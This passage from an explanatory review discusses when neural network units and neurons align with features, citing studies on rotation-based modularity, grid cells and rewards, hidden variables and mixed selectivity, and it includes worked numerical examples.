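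Axes that recur across networks also tend to be interpretable, at least when researchers extract them from the networks' activity. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into a small set of nonnegative dimensions. The dimensions that appeared in many models were more interpretable than those found in only one. But the extracted dimensions are not the models' own units, so this result does not show that the units are aligned.

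### Functions that separate only after a rotation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ask whether two functions of a network can be disrupted separately. They divide a layer's activity into one block for function A, one for function B and a remainder. The blocks can take three forms:

- **Units:** each block is a set of the original units.
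- **Rotation:** each block is a set of axes after a rotation.
- **Linear map:** each block is a set of axes after an invertible linear transformation, which may also stretch and shear the space.

The rotated code with units 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ shows why the form matters. Suppose function A needs e₁ and function B needs e₂. Setting the first unit to zero changes the recovered e₁ to 0.36e₁ + 0.48e₂ and the recovered e₂ to 0.48e₁ + 0.64e₂. This change damages both functions. Rotating the code back and then setting the first coordinate to zero removes e₁ and leaves e₂ intact. If the two features instead lie along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), no rotation puts both on axes, but an invertible linear map does.

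Saha and colleagues score the separation with a double dissociation index. They remove each block in turn and measure how far accuracy on each function falls. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, intended drops of 60 and 50 percentage points with unintended drops of 5 and 10 give an index of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

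They applied this to recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience, such as reporting the direction opposite to a stimulus or which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus activations, which are always positive, and others used tanh activations, which can be positive or negative. Both kinds were more than 95% accurate on all 11 tasks.

| Blocks | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
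|---|---|---|
| Units, assigned by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of units in the tanh network raised its index only to 0.08.

Both activation functions act on each unit separately, so both networks have a privileged basis, but only the softplus network had units that specialised by task. One would expect this from the nonnegativity results, but the comparison is an imperfect test of them. The two functions also differ in other ways, such as whether they level off for large inputs, and the training loss lacked the energy penalty that the theorems require. The comparison also concerns tasks rather than features, and a unit that serves only one task can still mix several features.

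In a second set of tanh networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, even a rotation did not separate the two decisions, but a linear map did, with an index of about 0.28. Removing the map's motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Removing a single direction that predicted motion well changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, which shows that a direction can carry information that the network does not need for its decision.

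Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible map could separate any two functions. In the motion and colour networks, the index averaged 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share a computation never scored above about 0.05.

Larger models gave a similar ordering. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, the researchers looked for separate blocks for a picture's content and artistic style, then found each picture's nearest neighbours within each block. With blocks of units, neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. Syntax and meaning in language models also separated better after a rotation than with blocks of units. These tests are weaker evidence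 than the results for the recurrent networks because they measure which examples lie close together, not whether removing a block disrupts a function.

A unit-level test can therefore show that functions do not align with units, but the functions may still be separable. If a linear code has linearly independent columns, an invertible map can always put the features on separate axes, however mixed the units are, so finding such a map is not evidence that the features align with units. Likewise, brain studies that find no voxels specialised for syntax or for meaning do not show that the two are inseparable. Saha and colleagues used the blocks from their models to predict brain activity, but they did not divide the brain recordings into blocks.

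### Rewards and grid cells

The entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation, offers a test of how the range of the data affects single cells. In 2019, two groups studied how rewards affect the regular firing pattern of its grid cells and got results that seemed to conflict. Boccara and colleagues found that the grid pattern warped towards rewarded locations, so the cells mixed position with reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the pattern but that the cells still encoded only position.

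Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed throughout a day, while Butler and colleagues alternated between sessions with fixed reward locations and sessions with random ones. Whittington and colleagues had already suggested that this difference was important, but their theorem requires independent features. Dorrell and colleagues point out that position and reward were dependent in both studies, because even Butler and colleagues rewarded some places much more often than others. The studies differed in range, because every combination of position and reward was possible in Butler's study, but some never occurred in Boccara's.

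A simplified version shows how this affects energy. Suppose an animal spends half its time at each end of a track and gets a reward on half of its visits to the right end. Let p be 1 at the right end and 0 at the left, and let r be 1 when the animal gets a reward and 0 otherwise. If rewards never occur at the left end, the mixed unit p − r is active only on unrewarded visits to the right end and is never negative, so it needs no bias. If 10% of visits to the left end also bring a reward, p − r is −1 on those visits, so the unit needs a bias of 1.

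| Rewards | Energy of the mixed unit | Energy of separate units for p and r |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the right end | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sometimes at the left end too | 1.70 | 0.80 |

Rewards are still five times as likely at the right end in the second case, but separate units are now better.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea by training linear recurrent networks, with nonnegative activity and energy penalties, to report their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the rewards were in one of two fixed locations, and in others they were scattered at random. The units stayed aligned as the share of rooms with fixed reward locations rose, and became mixed only when all the rooms had them. A real brain would probably switch more gradually because it tolerates small errors.

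The range condition fits both experiments, but neither was designed to test it, and the explanation came after the results. The two studies may also differ in more than where the rewards were placed. A stronger test would record from the same cells while changing only which combinations of position and reward can occur. It would also need to check the theory's other assumptions, because these recordings do not show whether the brain minimises activity energy or reads out position linearly.

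The same theory also offers an explanation for why grid cells form groups, each with its own spacing shared by all its cells. In models that represent position with waves, the best codes use spatial frequencies that are not whole-number multiples of one another. Dorrell and colleagues note that such waves are range independent, so the theory predicts separate cells for each group.

### When an unmeasured variable makes a unit look mixed

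Researchers have also recorded cells in the entorhinal cortex that seem to respond to several variables, such as position, heading direction and speed. Some of these cells may encode a single variable that the researchers did not measure.

Suppose a unit encodes only e₃, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Two other features, e₁ and e₂, each agree with e₃ 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent. All eight combinations occur, so the features are range independent and the best code is aligned. Now suppose a researcher measures only e₁ and e₂:

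| Measured features (e₁, e₂) | Average activity of the unit |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.88 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.88 |

The unit seems to add the two features. Measuring its information about each feature given the other solved the earlier problem with correlated features, but it doesn't help here. The unit carries roughly 0.18 bits about each, so it gets the lowest possible alignment score even though it encodes only one feature. Conditioning on e₃ would remove the error, but the researcher would have to know to measure e₃.

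Dorrell and colleagues showed that leaving a variable out of an analysis can make aligned units look mixed. Their linear recurrent network tracked its displacement from three objects, whose positions were correlated but range independent. The units were aligned, but those for the third object looked mixed when the analysis included only the other two. They do not think this explains all mixed cells. For instance, they accept evidence that cells tuned to both position and velocity are truly mixed and help the animal update its estimate of where it is.

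### Mixed units for flexible readout

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) recorded neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques and found neurons that responded to several task variables at once. They offered a different reason for mixed units, proposing that nonlinear mixing is useful because it lets a simple linear readout compute many functions.

Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and a later cell must respond when exactly one of them is 1. No aligned code allows a linear readout to do this, however many units it has. Any such readout is a function of e₁ plus a function of e₂, so its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The task requires totals of 0 and 2. Adding the mixed unit ReLU(e₁ + e₂ − 1), which is active only when both features are 1, solves the problem:

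answer = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × ReLU(e₁ + e₂ − 1)

A linear readout with a threshold can divide the four combinations into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways when there is one unit per feature, and in all 16 when the extra unit is added.

The theorems cover only readouts that recover the features themselves, so they do not apply, and are not contradicted, when later cells need nonlinear combinations of those features. But flexible readout cannot explain linear mixing, because a linear readout can compute anything from separate units for e₁ and e₂ that it can compute from a unit such as 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. The range account can explain linear mixing. In the networks of Dorrell and colleagues, missing combinations of feature values also led to nonlinear mixed units in tasks that did not require such units.

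Each account could be right for different cells. Dorrell and colleagues think flexible readout is probably important in the cerebellum and in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. But the accounts make different predictions. If an animal's decisions stay the same but combinations of features that were missing start to occur, the range account predicts less mixing. If every combination already occurs and the animal must learn a new rule that depends on two features together, the flexible-readout account predicts more nonlinear mixing.
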